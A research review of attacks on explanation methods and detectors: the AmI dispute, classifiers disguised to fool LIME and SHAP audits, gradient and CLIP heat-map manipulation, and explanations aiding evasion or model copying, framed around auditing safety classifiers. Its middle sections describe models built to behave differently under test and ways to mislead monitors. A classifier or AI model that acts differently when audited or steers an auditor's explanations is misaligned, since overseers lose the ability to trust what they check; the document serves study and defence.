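AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) is a detector for face recognition that Tao and colleagues presented in 2018. It assumes that a sound decision is based on features that people recognise, such as eyes, noses and mouths. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) describe the method in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. To find the neurons that represent a nose, AmI replaces the nose in one image with noses from others and records which neurons change. It then puts the original nose into other images and records which neurons stay the same. Neurons on both lists are called witnesses. AmI makes a copy of the network in which the witnesses are stronger and the other neurons weaker, and it flags an image if the two networks give different labels.

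The original AmI paper reported detection rates of 85% to 98% in six tests. A few months later, in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) tested AmI on altered images he had made without trying to evade it. AmI detected 0% of them and wrongly flagged 9.9% of ordinary images.

Carlini got the 0% by discarding every image that AmI would have flagged and trying again until one passed, which took a median of 25 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was about 3%, so AmI would have stopped nearly all single attempts. But an adversary who can check the outcome and try again needs only one success, and Carlini expects that an attack aimed at AmI would be much more efficient. He also points out that the AmI paper does not state what the adversary is assumed to know and be able to do (a threat model), so it is unclear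 whether success after repeated attempts counts as a failure of the defence.

#### The dispute about one setting

Ma and colleagues replied that AmI's performance depends heavily on a setting called β, which the original paper does not define. AmI multiplies the activation of each witness neuron by

1.15 + 1 − e^(−z/β)

where z is the activation's distance above the minimum, in standard deviations. At z = 3, the multiplier is 1.20 with the default β of 60 and 1.60 with a β of 5. A smaller β therefore makes the second network more different from the first.

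With the default setting, Ma and colleagues measured detection rates of only 19% to 66% in the six tests. They could reproduce the published rates exactly, but only by choosing β values from 8 to 19 to suit the attack, and a defender doesn't know in advance which attack to expect. They also found that AmI could detect images made with Carlini's method if β was 5, and they criticised him for considering only the images that AmI missed. The criticism is not entirely fair, since Carlini reported the false alarm rate, while they gave none for a β of 5 in their reply.

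Ma and Ye (2025) supplied the missing figures in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. They used Carlini's code to produce 6,705 images. Many of these failed to fool the face recognition network, and Ma and Ye counted those as benign.

| β | Correctly classified, flagged | Correctly classified, passed | Misclassified, flagged | Misclassified, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
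| 60 | 10 | 4,241 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 4,948 | 437 | 1,320 | 0 |

With a β of 5, AmI caught all 1,320 images that had fooled the network, but this shows little because it also flagged 92% of those that had not. The 92% may overstate the false alarm rate on ordinary photographs, because the images counted as benign were photographs altered in failed attempts to fool the network. The rows are also hard to compare, since the first covers only 4,264 images, of which 13 had fooled the network.

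Ma and Ye found that AmI's detection results also varied with the operating system and software framework, though they tested this on only a handful of images. They recommend counting false alarms as well as missed attacks in future evaluations.

AmI's premise is also doubtful for safety classifiers, because a verdict can rest entirely on features people recognise and still be wrong about harm. Refusal phrases are easy to recognise, for example, yet they made WildGuard pass harmful responses.

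### Models that behave differently when someone tests them

The adversary can also be the model's owner. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical company that wants to sell a biased classifier. Regulators can query the classifier but can't see inside it, so they use LIME or SHAP to find out which features it relies on.

Both methods query the model on altered inputs that often look unnatural, so a model can behave one way on real inputs and another way during the test. An exact Shapley calculation uses many versions of a prompt, only one of which is the real prompt.

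Suppose that a safety classifier flags every real prompt that contains word 1, whatever else the prompt says. But if a blank replaces any word, the verdict depends only on word 2. For a prompt that contains both words, the Shapley calculation uses these values:

| Version of the prompt | Ordinary classifier | Disguised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 1 | 1 |
| Word 1, blank | 1 | 0 |
| Blank, word 2 | 0 | 1 |
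| Two blanks | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary classifier, which always depends on word 1, gets scores of 1 for word 1 and 0 for word 2. The disguised classifier gets 0 for word 1 and 1 for word 2, although both give the same verdict on every real prompt. The Shapley values correctly summarise the four outputs, but three of those outputs are unrelated to how the classifier handles real users' prompts.

Slack and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida, each labelled as having a high or low risk of reoffending. Their biased classifier used only race. For altered records, the disguised version instead used one or two invented features unrelated to race.

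LIME no longer ranked race first for any of the held-out defendants. In one example, the disguise changed race's coefficient from −0.42 to 0 and an invented feature's from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. Race lost first place for 84% of the defendants when the disguise used one invented feature and for 67% when it used two. Slack and colleagues explain that SHAP's scores must add up to the output, which tends to spread the credit over several features when none dominates.

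The disguised classifier designed to fool LIME agreed with the biased classifier on every held-out defendant, but the one designed to fool SHAP agreed on only 91%, so it changed some of the decisions that the owner wanted to protect. The classifiers designed to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP, and those designed to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An auditor therefore has an advantage if the owner does not know which method to expect.

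The disguise works only if the model can tell altered records from real ones. When Slack and colleagues made the model less accurate at this, LIME and SHAP ranked race first again. Several defences therefore make the altered inputs more realistic. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes methods that draw replacement values from similar real data, restrict the permitted changes, or discard altered inputs that look abnormal.

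For text, an auditor can use edits that produce sentences a user could plausibly write, such as swapping the identity term in a complete sentence, as in HateCheck. A model's owner could still prepare for a published test suite, so new test cases are safer.

#### Multiplying the two scores

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, try to combine the strengths of LIME and SHAP. They first repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. LIME worked despite the disguise until the model could distinguish altered records with an F1 of about 0.75, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5 but declined more gradually. SHLIME multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. Its accuracy stayed above 0.8 up to an F1 of about 0.75 and then declined gradually.

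Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested SHLIME only against disguises designed for LIME or SHAP, not against one designed for the product of the two methods' scores. This makes the comparison unfair, since such disguises often fail against a method they weren't designed for. If a disguise reduces a feature's score on either method to zero, the product is also zero.

Multiplying LIME and SHAP scores also turns two negative scores into a positive one, which is a problem for anyone looking for detector-only features. In the worked example, both methods score a, b and c at 0.9, 0.1 and −0.6 on the classifier's output. The products are 0.81, 0.01 and 0.36, so c appears to raise the harm score even though it lowers it. Chauhan and colleagues miss this because they assume SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but these values can be negative.

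### Gradient maps that change while the prediction stays the same

Gradient methods don't need unnatural inputs, but an adversary can mislead them by changing the input itself. Two nearby points can have the same output and very different slopes. Consider

f = x₁ + 0.01 × sin(100x₂)

The second term adds a ripple that never changes the output by more than 0.01, but the slope with respect to x₂ is cos(100x₂), which swings between 1 and −1. Moving x₂ from 0 to about 0.031, a change too small to notice, takes the slope from 1 to −1 and reverses the sign of x₂'s score, although f has exactly the same value at both points.

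If an input moves by a small amount δ, its gradient changes by about H × δ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the function curves. Where the curvature is strong, a small change can turn the gradient in a new direction while the output hardly moves. The new map still shows the slope correctly, but it is a mistake to treat the slope at one point as an explanation of the model's answer.

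Baniecki and Biecek describe defences that penalise strong curvature during training, so that nearby inputs have similar gradients. Another defence is to average the maps from several attribution methods, which helps if the adversary has targeted only one of them.

Integrated gradients are steadier in the example, because with a zero baseline x₂ can never score above 0.01. But completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, not each feature's share, and the survey lists several successful attacks on integrated gradients. Nearly all the attacks it covers involve images or tables. At the time, Baniecki and Biecek found few studies of manipulated explanations for language models. Text may be harder to manipulate in this way, because words can't change by arbitrarily small amounts.

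*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, also covers the opposite case, in which the prediction changes but the explanation stays similar. This threatens alarms like ML-LOO, because monitoring the attribution map will not reveal an attack that misleads the classifier but keeps the map looking normal.

#### Heat maps of a vision-language model

Recent work has extended the attacks to newer models. *eXIAA* (2025) reports disrupting the explanations of images without significantly changing how the images were classified. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, did something similar with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP's heat maps show how closely each patch of an image matches a phrase.

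Babadi and Karimipour altered images to shift the heat map towards a chosen concept, such as "ground", while keeping CLIP's original label, such as "bench". They compared the highest-scoring patches before and after the alteration, measuring overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The ranges cover three versions of CLIP.

| Images | Overlap | Largest change in probability |
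|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 0.004 |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 0.000 |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 0.000 |

The predictions were stable, but the maps changed less than the paper suggests when it concludes that explanations "can be arbitrarily manipulated". An overlap of 0.5 means two thirds of the top patches stayed the same, and on Flickr30k roughly 84% to 93% did. The paper also seems to define the overlap on the map for the chosen concept rather than the map for the predicted label, which a user would consult to understand the prediction.

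It is also unclear which part of the method moved the maps. Babadi and Karimipour ran the attack with only the terms that target the map, and again with only the terms that protect the prediction. According to their table, the map moved more in the second case, which contradicts their description. They may have swapped two labels. The experiment shows that a heat map can shift while the prediction stays the same, but it gives little idea of how completely an adversary can control the map.

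### What explanations reveal to an attacker

Developers can use attributions to repair a classifier, and an adversary can use the same information to evade it. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security based on 75 studies, lists adversaries as one of three groups who use explanations, along with the designers and users of a model. In one study it describes, attributions for a malware detector identified parts of a file's header that strongly influenced the verdict.

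Such a result shows that these features influence the classifier, but not that an altered file still does damage, which depends on what the program does when someone runs it. The same problem arises with prompts. In the worked example, the feature with the largest score for d is a, the dangerous subject. Removing a lowers the classifier's score from 0.4 to −0.5, but it also lowers the harm from 1 to 0, so the lower score is correct. Someone who counts only changed verdicts could mistake this for a successful evasion.

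Explanations can also help an adversary copy a model. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which explanations helped to copy a model or expose private data. A linear model's gradient is its list of weights, so a single gradient explanation reveals them all. In one experiment on handwritten digits, copying a model to 95% accuracy took 10 queries when they returned gradients and 1,000 when they returned only labels. Anyone with a good copy of a classifier can compute attributions on it without the owner's help.

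Oksuz and colleagues warn that many studies overstate the role of explanations, because new attacks often improve several things at once. They recommend measuring

M(with explanations) − M(without explanations)

where M is the attack's success and everything else stays the same. In a study that made such a comparison on four sets of images, explanations improved the copy's accuracy by 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points. They find no type of explanation that is always unsafe and no defence that always works, and they note that there is much less evidence for text and language models than for images and tables.

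### Who should have access

Withholding explanations from the public prevents a service from giving attackers detailed scores, but Oksuz and colleagues note that adversaries can often derive their own explanations from a model's predictions. Leave-one-out, for example, requires only those predictions. Withholding explanations offers almost no protection when a guard model's weights are public.

Returning a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score hides more information, but not all of it. In the worked example, leave-one-out on the verdict assigns 0 to both a and b, which hides their influence, but it still assigns −1 to c. Limiting the number of queries would slow such calculations, but it would also hinder outside researchers.

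Auditors have a strong claim to more access than the public. Without explanations, they may not discover that a classifier relies on race, identity terms or the typical phrasing of a dataset. Auditors shouldn't have to rely on explanations from outside the model, because experiments by Slack and colleagues show that an owner who controls how the model responds to altered inputs can mislead them. They shouldn't depend on explanations the owner supplies either. Baniecki and Biecek describe experiments in which users needed an impractically large number of queries to detect a service returning false explanations.

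Separate levels of access would meet most of these needs. The public could receive a verdict and a way to appeal it, while approved auditors could inspect the model's weights and training data and run their own tests. An auditor looking for detector-only features also needs the generator's unfiltered answers, because the safety classifier hides some of the harm it is supposed to predict. The public should not receive those answers, so they are easier to restrict than the classifier's attributions.

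Audit records need protection too. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct a person's private data from the Shapley values in an explanation report. The risk is more direct with prompts, because a report that lists a score for every word usually contains the whole prompt.
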